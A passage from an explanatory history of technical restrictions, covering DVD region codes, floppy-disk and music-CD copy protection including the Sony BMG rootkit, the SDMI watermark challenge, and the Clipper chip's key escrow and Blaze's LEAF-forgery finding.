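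The designers expected region-free players to show the map, since they had no fixed region. But many of these players used one region setting at a time. Some kept the setting that had worked for the previous disc, so a player that had just shown an ordinary American DVD would start *The Patriot* as a Region 1 player. Other models let the owner choose the region or matched it to the disc automatically. Once set to Region 1, the player ran the disc just as an American player would.

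By the end of November 2000 the trade press was reporting that the method had failed. It also caused problems on some genuine Region 1 players, and studios used it on only a handful of discs. The studios had moved the check from the player to the disc, but the check still depended on the player reporting its region correctly.

### Why shops sold region-free players openly

A region check made a player less useful to the buyer and earned its manufacturer nothing. Manufacturers objected to the burden at an industry conference in Brussels in September 1996, pointing out that people in Russia, China and South America often bought video recorders from abroad. Regional models also made it harder to move unsold stock between markets. Film distributors had a similar problem with discs. *Hollow Man*, for example, needed nine DVD versions for different territories and languages.

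Manufacturers accepted the codes to get the CSS license, so they had a reason to include a region check but no reason to make it strong. A player was a better product if customers could easily unlock it, and shops that unlocked players for them had something extra to sell. By March 2000, players that accepted all regions were on the market, mostly unbranded models from Asian suppliers. Some retailers in Europe removed the restriction themselves. Elkins doubts the story about Brown's unplayable gift because Downing Street probably had access to a region-free player.

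The big studios pushed for region codes, but Koji Hase, chairman of the industry group behind the DVD, said in 2000 that most Japanese animation producers and small Hollywood studios preferred to sell region-free discs to as many people as possible.

The customers were also hard to present as pirates, because they had paid for their imported DVDs and the studio or one of its distributors had received the money. Rights holders still tried to use copyright law against the trade. In 1998 the president of Warner Home Video warned that distributing Region 1 discs in Britain infringed local rights. A year later Pathe, which was showing *The Blair Witch Project* in European cinemas, hired a firm to monitor sales of the American DVD there.

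American law supported region codes more firmly than American shops and viewers did. In its 2003 review of exemptions to the ban on circumvention, the US Copyright Office received more complaints about region codes than about any other issue. The head of the office accepted that merely watching a lawfully bought foreign disc does not infringe copyright, but the office still rejected an exemption for people who circumvented the codes.

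### Regulators in Australia and Europe

In December 2000 Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, warned people to be careful when buying a DVD player, because many did not realize that it might not play imported discs. The regulator stressed that this was an artificial barrier, unlike the older technical differences between American and Australian television. American discs offered more titles and more extras. Australian shops could not import DVDs for resale, but copyright law let individuals buy them abroad for their own use. Region codes could prevent those buyers from playing them.

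The ACCC also investigated prices. DVDs that cost about $20 in the United States sold for the equivalent of up to $26 in Australia, and Australians could find far more cheap American DVDs online than among Region 4 discs. By May 2001 the regulator had concluded that the codes were a way to charge different prices in different countries.

In June 2001 the European Commission announced its own inquiry after complaints from consumers. It wrote to seven major distributors, according to The Independent's *Brussels commissioner investigates higher price of DVDs in Europe*. Consumer groups said Europeans paid about $17 to $27 for a DVD, compared with $15 to $25 in the United States. The film companies replied that dividing the world into regions made royalties easier to collect and reduced the risk of piracy. In a speech reported by Out-Law, a legal news service, the competition commissioner, Mario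 Monti, objected to any system that gave "greater protection than the intellectual property rights themselves". If the Commission found against the studios, it could fine them up to 10 percent of their annual DVD sales in Europe.

The Commission later told the European Parliament that it had decided not to pursue the case because prices in the two regions had converged. This leaves open whether the codes had raised prices earlier, and whether imports and region-free players had helped bring them down.

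Australia went further on the right to circumvent. Sony had sued a man who sold chips that let PlayStation consoles play games from other regions. In 2002 the competition regulator, the ACCC, intervened to oppose Sony's reading of the law. It feared that a win for Sony would expose sellers of modified DVD players to similar lawsuits, according to an ACCC submission to Parliament. By early 2006 the country's highest court had ruled that the ban on circumvention did not cover this kind of region check. A trade agreement with the United States brought in stricter rules, but those rules exempted region codes, so region-free players stayed legal. New Zealand's copyright law does not protect the codes.

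### When different prices help buyers

Charging different prices in different countries can benefit poorer customers. Suppose that 100 people in a rich country would each pay up to $20 for a film and 100 people in a poorer country would each pay up to $8. If the studio must set a single world price, it earns $2,000 by charging $20 and $1,600 by charging $8, so it charges $20 and nobody in the poorer country buys the film. If a region code keeps the markets apart, the studio can charge both prices and earn $2,800, and all 200 people get the film.

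The result changes if people in the poorer country would pay $15. The studio's best single price is then $15, which brings in $3,000. Separate prices raise its revenue to $3,500, but the extra $500 comes entirely from customers in the richer country, and the same people get the film either way.

Dunt, Gans and King examined whether region codes could be justified in this way or simply restricted competition in *The Economic Consequences of DVD Regional Restrictions* (2002). They acknowledged some arguments in the codes' favor. A local distributor that pays to advertise a film may lose sales to importers who paid nothing toward the advertising, and higher DVD prices in Australia could make producing Australian films more attractive.

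The three economists weighed this against harms to people who never imported a disc. Studios released fewer titles in regions with less demand, which gave people there less reason to buy a DVD player. A portable player was worth less to a traveler if it could not play discs bought or rented along the way. They concluded that this kind of pricing "may benefit the seller but it will often lead to a social loss", and that removing the codes would probably leave consumers better off.

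Their conclusion is convincing for Australia, where many buyers could afford American prices and gained little from a separate market. It is weaker for poor countries where, without region codes, studios would have charged more than most people could pay. The codes made lower prices possible there, but Yu warns that studios may still not offer them, because they can often earn more by selling to a wealthy minority.

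### Who got past the codes, and who never tried

Region codes stopped some people and hardly affected others. Most viewers in the United States never noticed them, according to Elkins, because Region 1 usually got films first and in the best editions. The exceptions were people who wanted films with no American release, such as fans of Japanese animation and art cinema, and immigrants who wanted films from home. Some video shops in immigrant neighborhoods relied on region-free players. In Europe the codes were a nuisance, but buyers and retailers easily got around them. In much of Asia, many people watched films on video CDs, an older format with no region codes.

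So the people with the strongest reasons to import discs were the most likely to buy a region-free player. Casual buyers were more likely to be stopped, but they were also less likely to want a foreign disc, particularly one in another language. In *Revisiting Region Codes* (Antenna, 2014), Elkins concludes that the codes "worked only partially". Their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the imports that would have happened without them.

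Studios shortened the gaps between release dates that region codes were meant to protect. *Braveheart* took seven months to reach cinemas around the world in 1995, and *The Patriot* took about one month in 2000, Dunt and colleagues found. By the time the American DVD of *The Patriot* came out with its enhanced region check, the film probably had little of its foreign cinema run left to protect. Studios shortened the gaps largely because pirates were supplying copies in the meantime. In 2003 the rental chain Blockbuster argued that region codes had made piracy worse, because the delays they supported gave pirates more time to sell copies before the official release.

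The codes failed if the aim was to keep the old release schedule. They may still have given studios and local distributors a few useful years, and the studios thought them worth keeping even though many people could bypass them. Of the two formats that competed to replace the DVD, Blu-ray had region codes and HD DVD did not. New Line released *Hairspray* on Blu-ray in November 2007 but held back the HD DVD until early 2008, so that it could sell the film in separate markets before a region-free version appeared.

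Blu-ray, which won the contest to succeed DVD, kept a looser version of region coding. It has three regions instead of six, and studios can choose whether to use them. Its developers considered leaving Australia and New Zealand region-free but grouped them with Europe and Africa. Most discs in the newer 4K format play in any region.

Streaming services brought geographic restrictions back in a stronger form. Netflix and the BBC's iPlayer use the internet address of a viewer's device to estimate the viewer's location, and offer only what they have the rights to show there. The company's server now enforces the restriction, so the customer has no region setting to change. Viewers can still disguise their location by routing the connection through a computer in another country. But if the service recognizes that computer's address, it can block everyone who connects through it, whereas the studios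 could not alter a region-free DVD player once a shop had sold it.

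## Copy protection on floppy disks and music CDs

The studios could influence DVD players through the CSS license, but nobody had that control over personal computers, whose owners can run any program they choose, including programs that copy disks. Software publishers in the 1980s and record companies in the 2000s still tried to stop people from copying disks and CDs on them.

### Disks that ordinary copying missed

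The Apple II, a popular early home computer, had a routine for copying floppy disks. It worked only on disks that stored data in a standard pattern of rings, called tracks, each divided into sectors. But a program could run from a disk with any layout, as long as the disk also held instructions for reading it. As Nooney explains in *'Don't Copy That Floppy'*, publishers exploited this difference by placing tracks between the usual ones, changing the marks that identified sectors or laying the data out in a spiral. The copying routine then either reported an error or produced a disk that looked fine but didn't work.

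In January 1981 the hobbyist magazine *MICRO* printed an ad from a new company, Omega Software Systems, for Locksmith, a $74.95 program that copied a disk bit by bit, whatever its layout. Software publishers threatened to pull their advertising from the magazine, and its editor apologized in March.

Omega presented Locksmith as a way to make backups. Publishers doubted this, but customers did need backups. Apple told owners in its manual that a disk lasted about 40 working hours on average and advised them to keep more than one copy of a program. The software company Sir-Tech examined a random sample of faulty disks returned by customers and found that 13 percent had physical damage, some of it from peanut butter and jam. A replacement could take weeks or months to arrive, and customers of VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, at first had to pay $30 for a backup disk.

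VisiCalc's copy protection ruined some genuine disks. The program tried to write over the disk it was running from. Genuine disks had a tab that was supposed to stop the drive from writing, so only copies should have been damaged. But some of Apple's drives ignored the tab, and paying customers' disks stopped working after a while. Dan Bricklin, one of VisiCalc's creators, described the problem at the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004).

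### Vault v. Quaid and the right to a backup

Copying every bit on a disk does not reproduce a physical mark on its surface. Vault sold software publishers a disk named PROLOK that carried such a mark, called a fingerprint. Vault's program on the disk checked for the fingerprint and blocked the publisher's software from running without it. The federal court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found in *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software Ltd* (1987) that buyers usually didn't know their software came on a PROLOK disk.

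Quaid Software responded in September 1983 with RAMKEY, a feature of its copying disk. In its later form, RAMKEY intercepted the requests that Vault's program sent to the computer and made it appear that the original disk was in the drive. Vault revised PROLOK in 1984, and Quaid adapted RAMKEY the same year. Vault sued for $100 million.

Quaid's owner admitted that RAMKEY's only purpose was to help people duplicate protected programs. Vault still lost, because copyright law let people who owned a program copy it "for archival purposes only". Vault demonstrated that an ordinary copy, which would not run by itself, could restore an erased original, but such a copy could not replace a disk burned in a house fire. In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd* (Reavley, 1988), the appeals court held that owners could make a working backup to guard against any kind of accident. RAMKEY therefore had a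 substantial lawful use, and Quaid could sell it even though the company knew that some customers used it for piracy. Section 1201 later removed this defense, as the DeCSS case showed.

### Why business publishers gave up

Ashton-Tate, which published the dBASE database program, dropped copy protection from all its products on August 19, 1986. The company said it did so because customers had difficulty installing and backing up programs, and it promised to enforce its copyrights "vigorously" (Ashton-Tate, 1986). The protection had mostly failed to deter piracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ashton-Tate Ends Copy Protection*. A week earlier Lotus, which published the spreadsheet 1-2-3, had said that about 400 of its biggest customers could remove the protection from their copies.

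In September 1987 Lotus announced that the next version of 1-2-3 would have no copy protection. InfoWorld (1987) reported that many users welcomed the news but some corporate computer managers were uneasy. When that version came out, it still had a mild form of protection that let legal users make backups. According to the OS/2 Museum, a website on computing history, even this became impractical in the 1990s because it relied on floppy disks and customers wanted to install software over networks.

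Copy protection also led to expensive calls to customer support. A participant in the Computer History Museum's workshop had heard that the Department of Defense refused to buy protected software, which forced Lotus to drop copy protection, but wanted a historian to check the story.

Publishers could turn to contracts and copyright law instead. In a 1985 interview, reprinted in Computer Ads from the Past's *ComputerWorld Interviews Lotus' Mitch Kapor (1985)*, Lotus's founder suggested that large customers might take responsibility for how their staff used the software. From 1988 a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, pressed companies to let it audit their computers. In its first case, teams at the car rental company Hertz checked perhaps 500 machines against purchase records. About 96 percent of the software was legal, and Hertz paid roughly $30,000 for the rest.

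Ken Wasch, who ran the association, thought fear of such audits persuaded many companies to buy licenses. The association didn't pursue people who copied games at home, because that would have cost more than it brought in. The games industry instead moved to consoles and cartridges, according to *Copyright and DRM*. Business publishers could manage without technical restrictions because their main customers kept records and wanted to avoid lawsuits.

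### The public challenge of 2000

The record companies had a harder problem because the music on an ordinary CD is unencrypted, and by 2000 computer owners could turn it into small compressed files, such as MP3s, and share them online. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, wanted new music players to block such files.

SDMI planned to use watermarks, changes to a recording that carry information but are too slight to hear. A robust watermark survives compression, which damages a fragile one. Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, inferred that the plan combined the two. A player that detected the robust mark but found the fragile one damaged could treat the song as compressed and reject it. But the marks couldn't show who had compressed the song, so players would also have rejected compressed files that people had made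 from their own CDs.

From September 15 to October 8, 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat six technologies. For each of the four that were watermarks, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Entrants had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and could submit their attempts to a website that reported whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked. Craver, Felten and colleagues, most of them at Princeton and Rice universities, began by comparing the two versions of the first song.

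| Watermark | What the team found | How the team defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Faint echoes whose timing changed every fiftieth of a second | Measured how the mark had changed each frequency in the first song, and reversed that change in the second |
| B | Gaps near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz | Filled the gaps with random values |
| C | Bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz | Shifted the pitch by about a quarter tone, or filtered out the sound around that frequency |
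| F | The paper describes no pattern | Varied the timing of the music by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

The website accepted all four attacks. SDMI's "golden ears", the listeners hired to judge the sound, approved the results for watermark C, but whether the other attacks had damaged the music too much remained disputed.

The other two technologies, D and E, seemed intended to stop people from making CDs of songs from different albums. The team could not determine whether it had defeated them, because the website for D was faulty and SDMI provided no music to study for E. Technology D added a short authentication track to each CD, and the team found only 16 bits of information in that track. If the track held nothing else, only 65,536 versions were possible, and at 9 kilobytes each, all of them would fit on a single CD.

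These results are strong evidence against the watermarks, because a real attacker would have had more information than the entrants and no three-week deadline. An attacker could also have left the robust mark in place and repaired the fragile one, which the contest rules did not allow.

The researchers turned down a share of the prize because accepting it required keeping their findings secret. On April 9, 2001, SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned them that publishing could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. Felten (2001) told a workshop in Pittsburgh on April 26 that the team would not present its paper, although the reviewers had "enthusiastically recommended" it.

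The threat did not keep the findings secret. Several websites published Oppenheim's leaked letter, and one also posted the whole paper. The team presented its work that August at a security conference in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because the organizations that had tried to stop the paper were likely to keep trying.

### Sony BMG's hidden software

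In 2005 Sony BMG, the world's second-largest record company, faced a scandal over music CDs that installed copy protection software on buyers' computers. The discs had to play in ordinary CD players, which could not decrypt music, so the restriction had to work on the computer. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* examines the two systems Sony BMG used. First4Internet's XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and SunnComm's MediaMax was on 37 titles and more than 20 million discs.

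When a buyer put one of these discs into a Windows computer, Windows's autorun feature started a program on the disc. If the installation went ahead, the program added a driver, software that sat between the CD drive and other programs. When another program tried to read the music on a protected disc, XCP's driver replaced the sound with noise, and MediaMax's made the disc sound badly scratched. Buyers could still listen with a player program on the disc, which usually let them make three copies of the album.

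The protection software on music CDs was easy to avoid. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc stopped autorun. The software was near the disc's outer edge, so covering the edge with tape or felt-tip ink kept the computer from reading it. On a Mac, XCP did nothing and MediaMax installed only if the owner started the installer. On a Windows computer that already had MediaMax, the owner could turn off the driver with one command and then delete its file.

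The restriction therefore worked only while the software stayed on the computer, and most owners had no reason to want it there. XCP dealt with this by installing a rootkit, a program that hides other software and that intruders often use to conceal their presence. The rootkit intercepted the owner's requests to Windows for lists of files or running programs and removed every name that began with "$sys$" from the results. RAMKEY had used the same technique to deceive a copy-protection program.

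MediaMax did not hide itself in this way, but it installed its driver before showing the license agreement and left it there even if the computer's owner declined. In that case the driver normally stopped working when the owner switched the computer off, but inserting a MediaMax disc again could turn it on permanently. Both systems also contacted a server whenever someone inserted a protected disc, which made it possible to record which album people played and when.

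Earlier copy protection had some of the same hostility to owners. When early Microsoft programs detected a debugger, they displayed the message "The tree of evil bears bitter fruit. Now trashing program disk" and made the floppy drive grind.

### The damage to buyers' computers

On October 31, 2005, Mark Russinovich reported that a rootkit detector he had been testing had found XCP's rootkit on his computer. The rootkit hid any files whose names began with a certain prefix, and at least two malicious programs used it to hide themselves. MediaMax had a different flaw, which let anyone with an account on the computer alter its program files. Someone with limited access could plant code in those files, and the code would probably run with almost complete control of the computer the next time another user played a protected disc. Sony BMG's first patch for this flaw could itself run the planted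 code.

Removing the software was difficult and sometimes risky. To get XCP's original uninstaller, owners had to fill out a form, wait for an email, fill out a second form, install some software and wait for another email. If they deleted XCP's files by hand without changing the right Windows settings, the CD drive or the whole computer could stop working. After a public outcry, the companies offered uninstallers that were easier to get, but these left behind a component that any malicious website could use to run its own programs on the computer.

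Some of these flaws were mistakes, but hiding the software and installing it without consent were deliberate. Halderman and Felten attribute these choices partly to incentives. The companies that made the software were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and each additional computer with their software installed made their systems more attractive to other record labels. Sony BMG had more to lose but probably knew less about how the software worked.

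Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and let buyers exchange them for unprotected ones. Customers and governments took legal action, and the company settled the main class actions in 2006 and a US Federal Trade Commission case in 2007.

People who had bought the CDs suffered most of the harm. Anyone who downloaded the same songs from a file-sharing network avoided both the restriction and the rootkit. Copy protection on floppy disks had also often led even licensed users to look for unprotected copies, which were easier to back up and often more reliable.

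### Did it stop casual copying?

Publishers could reply that they wanted to deter ordinary customers from making copies for friends, and never expected to stop determined pirates. Nooney agrees that most floppy-disk protection was meant to deter this casual copying. Halderman and Felten likewise believe that record executives knew CD protection could not stop file sharing. But someone who can't get a copy of a friend's CD might buy one.

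The evidence from floppy disks is mixed. A survey analyst testified in Vault's case that in 1984 there was one unauthorized copy of software in use for every authorized one. Protection had clearly not stopped copying, but there might have been more without it. Bricklin recalled that sales of every protected product rose once its publisher removed the protection, but this doesn't show that removing it caused the rise, because software sales were already growing fast. Ashton-Tate's quarterly revenue was up 78 percent on the previous year just before it dropped protection. The publishers' own decisions are better evidence, because they could see both their sales and their support costs. The largest ones decided that protecting business software wasn't worth the trouble.

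The reply is less convincing for Sony BMG's CDs. The software let buyers burn three copies, which they could give to friends, but did not let them move songs directly to an iPod, even though doing so was lawful. A system aimed only at casual copying would have blocked the copies for friends and allowed the transfers. Halderman and Felten point to other motives. A label that controlled copying to portable players could charge extra for it, and another part of Sony sold players that competed with the iPod.

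So many customers wanted to use iPods that Sony BMG sent anyone who filled out a form on its website instructions for getting around its own protection. The customer used the player on the disc to save the songs as protected files, burned those files to a blank CD, and copied that CD into Apple's iTunes program as unprotected files. Some people probably gave up partway through, but they already owned the album and had little reason to buy it again.

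### The move to unprotected downloads

Copy protection lasted longer on songs sold as downloads. Apple would not let other companies use FairPlay, its protection system, so a record company that insisted on protection could sell downloads for the iPod only through Apple. Unprotected files played on an iPod no matter which store sold them.

EMI began selling unprotected songs through Apple in 2007. By early 2008 all four major record companies were selling them through Amazon, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would remove protection from all the songs in its store. The record companies lost little, since they had already been selling the same music on unprotected CDs. They also no longer depended on Apple to reach iPod owners.

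## The Clipper chip: encryption with a copy of the key for the government

Film studios and record companies restricted their products to protect sales, but the US government proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 to preserve its ability to wiretap. The chip would encrypt telephone calls too strongly for ordinary eavesdroppers, but the government would keep copies of the keys needed to decrypt them. Keeping copies of keys with a third party so that it can decrypt messages later is called key escrow.

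### AT&T's encrypted telephone

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,200 device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. If both people on a call had one, the devices digitized their voices and encrypted them with DES, the Data Encryption Standard. Criminals who had tried voice encryption before had usually given up because the equipment was bulky and the sound was poor. AT&T's device was small and sounded good. *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (Denning, 1994) reports that police expected many criminals to start using such products. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was a leading academic defender of Clipper.

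The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative that would keep wiretaps working. Officials persuaded AT&T to use it and agreed to buy a large number of the devices. On April 16, 1993, the government announced the Clipper chip and AT&T announced that its device would contain one. AT&T recalled the DES models, which soon disappeared from the market. Matt Blaze, then a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells this history in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). He learned of the plan from the *New York Times*.

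### Three keys and a 128-bit block

The NSA had designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack. Its 80-bit key had about 16.8 million (2^24) times as many possible values as the 56-bit DES key. On that basis, the NSA's chief lawyer, Stewart Baker, called the new hardware "sixteen million times stronger" than DES in a magazine article, *Don't Worry Be Happy* (Baker, 1994).

The government kept Skipjack's design secret because engineers who knew it could have built the cipher into products without escrow, which would have given criminals strong encryption that the government could not read. Skipjack was therefore available only inside chips that resisted attempts to open and study them.

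The two devices on a call agreed on a session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also contained two permanent keys, a unit key unique to that chip and a family key shared by all the chips. At the start of a call, the chip put an encrypted copy of the session key into a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which the device sent down the line.

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
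|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Shows a wiretapper which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets a wiretapper with the unit key decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered LEAF |

The chip encrypted the whole block again with the family key. Someone who had only the family key could read the serial number but not the session key.

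The government kept its copy of each unit key in two shares. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, held one share, and an office of the Treasury held the other. A computer generated the first share at random, then made the second by comparing the first with the unit key, writing a 1 wherever the bits differed and a 0 wherever they matched. If a four-bit unit key were 1011 and the first share 0110, the second share would be 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives 1011 again. One share alone is useless, because any unit key could have produced it.

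Officers from both agencies had to be present while a machine programmed the chips, at about 120 an hour. They took the encrypted key shares away on floppy disks and put them in safes that no officer could open alone. *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 article by Denning and Miles Smid, describes these precautions in detail. Denning had reviewed the system for the government, and Smid managed the escrow program at NIST.

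### One wiretapped call

Suppose the police have a court order to tap the telephone of a suspect who owns one of AT&T's devices. In mid-1994 the procedure worked like this:

1. The suspect calls an associate, and they switch on encryption. The two devices agree on a session key, and each displays four characters calculated from it. The callers can read these aloud to check that nobody has put another device between them.
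2. Each chip makes a LEAF, and the devices exchange them. Neither chip will decrypt anything until it has accepted the other's LEAF. The callers then talk, and the chips encrypt both voices with the session key.
3. The telephone company sends a copy of everything on the line to a monitoring center. Agents there suspect encryption and connect the line to a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board. It removes the outer layer of each LEAF with the family key and displays the serial numbers.
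4. The agents send the suspect's serial number to NIST and the Treasury and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer has to confirm this.
5. Two officers from each agency carry that agency's share to the monitoring center on disk. The processor combines the shares into the unit key.
6. The processor uses the unit key to decrypt the session key in the LEAF, and the session key to decrypt the call. The suspect's unit key is enough for both voices, because both ends use the same session key.
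7. Later calls from the device have new session keys, but the agents now have the unit key and can decrypt those calls almost immediately. They can also go back to calls they recorded while they were waiting.
8. When the court order runs out, the agents erase the unit key and send confirmation to both agencies.

The government planned to replace the couriers with electronic delivery and to supply keys within two hours of a valid request. When Denning and Smid described the system, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

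All of this depended on the second step. If a caller could use Skipjack without sending a genuine LEAF, the agents would have no session key to decrypt, however well the agencies guarded their safes. The chip in the other person's device was supposed to prevent this by rejecting false LEAFs.

### What the receiving chip could test

In 1994 Blaze found that the chip could not do this reliably. The NSA had given him sample laptop encryption cards that contained a more advanced escrow chip. Unlike the telephone device, the card let a program submit LEAFs to the chip and see which ones it accepted.

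*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes tests in which the chip rejected a LEAF if even one of its 128 bits was wrong. The chip also rejected a genuine LEAF from an earlier session key. But the receiving chip had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it couldn't decrypt the session key inside the LEAF to see whether it was the right one. It also couldn't tell whether the serial number was the sender's. It could only remove the outer layer of encryption, calculate a checksum from the session key and other values it already had, and see whether the result matched the checksum in the LEAF.

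A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. If someone submits 128 random bits, the chip decrypts them into another random-looking block. About once in 65,536 tries, that block contains the right checksum. When it does, the chip accepts the block, even though its serial number and session key are nonsense.

A sender could therefore forge a LEAF without the family key or any knowledge of Skipjack's design. A program could generate random blocks and test them on the sender's own card until the card accepted one. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the same block, and the two parties could communicate with the full strength of Skipjack. A wiretapper who removed the outer layer of encryption would find a valid checksum but no usable session key. Blaze noted that another programmer, Ken Shirriff, had suggested this weakness in an online newsgroup that January.

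### Why 28 minutes became 42

Blaze's equipment took about 38 milliseconds to generate and test each block. An average search needed 65,536 tests, which took:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

An earlier draft, dated May 20, 1994, had given 28 minutes. *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (Bellovin, 1994), a summary that a colleague posted with Blaze's permission, explains this figure as 32,768 tries at about 50 milliseconds each. That is half the correct number of tries. Halving works for a brute-force search through a list of keys, because each failed try rules out a key. Trying random LEAFs is more like rolling a die, where a six takes six rolls on average because a failed roll rules nothing out. The final paper doubled the number of tries and used a shorter time for each. At 50 milliseconds a try, the average would have been about 55 minutes.

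A 42-minute delay was too long for starting a telephone call, but it mattered less for email and stored files. Blaze built a file-encryption program that searched for a false LEAF while the user kept working. Sixty cards searching together would have needed less than 45 seconds to find one. The attack did not work on AT&T's telephone device, which had no outside connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

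The flaw did not help eavesdroppers decrypt a call or change an email. A sender who used a false LEAF was, if anything, safer, because the government could no longer use the escrowed key to decrypt the message.

Increasing the checksum from 16 bits to 32 would have made the search impractical, because the same card would have needed about five years on average. The 128-bit LEAF had no room for the extra 16 bits, but Blaze and Bellovin thought of leaving 16 bits of the session key out of it, which a wiretapper could then find by brute force in a few seconds. Denning and Smid expected production cards to count false LEAFs and pause or lock after too many. Blaze warned that an attacker who could add noise to a connection might then lock an innocent person's device.

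None of these repairs would have stopped two people who had agreed to cheat. In one of Blaze's methods, the sender sent no LEAF, and the receiving device generated one and fed it back to itself. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung found a method that was harder to notice. The two parties encrypted their conversation with one key and made their LEAFs from another. Wiretappers who followed every official step would recover the wrong key and get what looked like random data. This method worked without a delay and with a checksum of any length, but it needed equipment that let users handle session keys and LEAFs outside the sealed hardware.

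Frankel and Yung also got one Clipper chip to communicate under another chip's LEAF. The serial number in a LEAF therefore did not prove which chip had encrypted a message. Criminals could lead agents to request the unit key of someone uninvolved in the crime, or a defendant could use a LEAF as a false alibi.

### NIST's answer

The *New York Times* put Blaze's finding on its front page, and NIST responded on June 2, 1994, with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement said that users' messages were still secure and that Blaze's method was too slow for telephone calls. It said government researchers had known that users could disable the wiretap feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". It added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption on top of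 Clipper's.

This was true for two conspirators, who could both install the same unescrowed program and did not need Skipjack. NIST was also right about telephones, which Blaze himself thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap evidence.

The answer is less convincing for someone who wants to write privately to people with ordinary Clipper devices. A second layer of encryption works only if the recipient has it too, whereas a false LEAF would have worked with any standard device. Whoever wrote the first program would also have done most of the work. Blaze expected others to download and install such programs without special skill, as they already did with tools for removing copy protection from software. The user would not have had to do anything during the 42 minutes the computer needed.

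The plan depended on most people using escrowed encryption because it was what they could easily buy. NIST made clear that the plan did not require stopping determined people when it agreed that they had easy ways around the chip.

### The case for escrow

Denning's argument for this plan began with the value of wiretaps. American courts approved 7,467 wiretaps between 1982 and 1991, and these had led to 35,851 arrests and 19,259 convictions by the end of 1991. Almost two thirds of the orders were for drug cases. The FBI credited one investigation with stopping a Chicago gang from shooting down an airliner on Libya's behalf. The law allowed a wiretap only if other methods had failed, were unlikely to work or were too dangerous, so Denning thought police could not easily replace wiretaps. Much of this evidence came from the police and the FBI, who had an interest in keeping them.

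Denning also argued that Clipper would improve privacy. Most telephone calls had no encryption, so anyone with access to the line could listen. Clipper would shut out illegal eavesdroppers, and even the police would have to apply to two agencies and leave a record. Baker added that Clipper gave the government no new authority to listen and only preserved the wiretaps courts already allowed.

Critics asked why criminals would use a telephone that the police could tap. Denning replied that criminals were often careless and made incriminating remarks even when they suspected a tap. She added that they also had to talk to people outside their own circle, whose equipment might work only with Clipper, and that escrowed encryption would still protect them from rival criminals.

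Baker replied that the aim was to prevent a future in which every $80 telephone had an "encrypt" button and the police couldn't break the encryption. Criminals could already buy special encryption equipment, but they had to supply it to everyone in the conspiracy, and few had the discipline. Baker quoted a friend in the FBI who said, "Nobody will build secure phones just to sell to the Gambino family," and argued that if banks, companies and government agencies bought escrowed devices, manufacturers would have little reason to make anything else.

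A restriction that people can avoid may still work if the restricted product becomes the standard one, as DVD players without copy buttons did. Player manufacturers needed the CSS license, but the government had nothing that telephone buyers needed as much. It could buy Clipper devices itself, endorse Clipper as secure and make escrowed products easier to export than other strong encryption. These measures gave some manufacturers a reason to cooperate but did little for ordinary customers.

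### Why Clipper did not spread

AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product. Its device cost more than $1,000, and a private conversation required two of them. Ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software at almost no extra cost. A free encryption program called PGP was already spreading on the internet, which alarmed Baker.

Other encryption was moving into software, but Clipper had to stay in hardware. Programmers would have taken a software version apart, learned its secret cipher, Skipjack, and been able to use it without the LEAF. The escrow system therefore depended on keeping the cipher secret in a chip, which kept the price high.

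Secrecy also made the Skipjack cipher harder to trust, because most cryptographers could not check it for faults, as with CSS. The government invited a few outside experts, including Denning, to examine the design. They found no significant risk that it contained a hidden way in or that any known method could break it. Other experts had to trust these findings, and the design came from the NSA, which also intercepted communications. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

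The store of unit keys was another reason not to buy a Clipper device. Each device sold would have made the store more attractive to spies and criminals. A thief with the family key and both shares of a unit key could have decrypted any recorded call from that device. Denning and Smid describe safeguards against such theft, including double-locked safes and audit records, but do not assess how well they would have worked. These safeguards also could not protect users from a change of policy, because the attorney general had written the rules for releasing keys and could alter them without public notice. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

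Some opponents suspected that the government would eventually make escrow compulsory, since a voluntary system seemed bound to fail. Baker repeatedly denied that it would. A ban on other encryption might have led law-abiding companies to adopt escrow, but it would have required a much harder political fight, and criminals could still have used encryption programs already in circulation.

Clipper, like Microsoft's document controls, failed mainly because few people wanted it. Blaze's finding, its one technical break, was embarrassing but mattered much less than the exposed key did for DVDs. AT&T's telephone device was safe from the search for false LEAFs, and still no other company made one. Blaze himself wrote in 2011 that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger design. He blamed the cost of special hardware and the danger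 of a growing store of keys.

### Wiretaps without escrow

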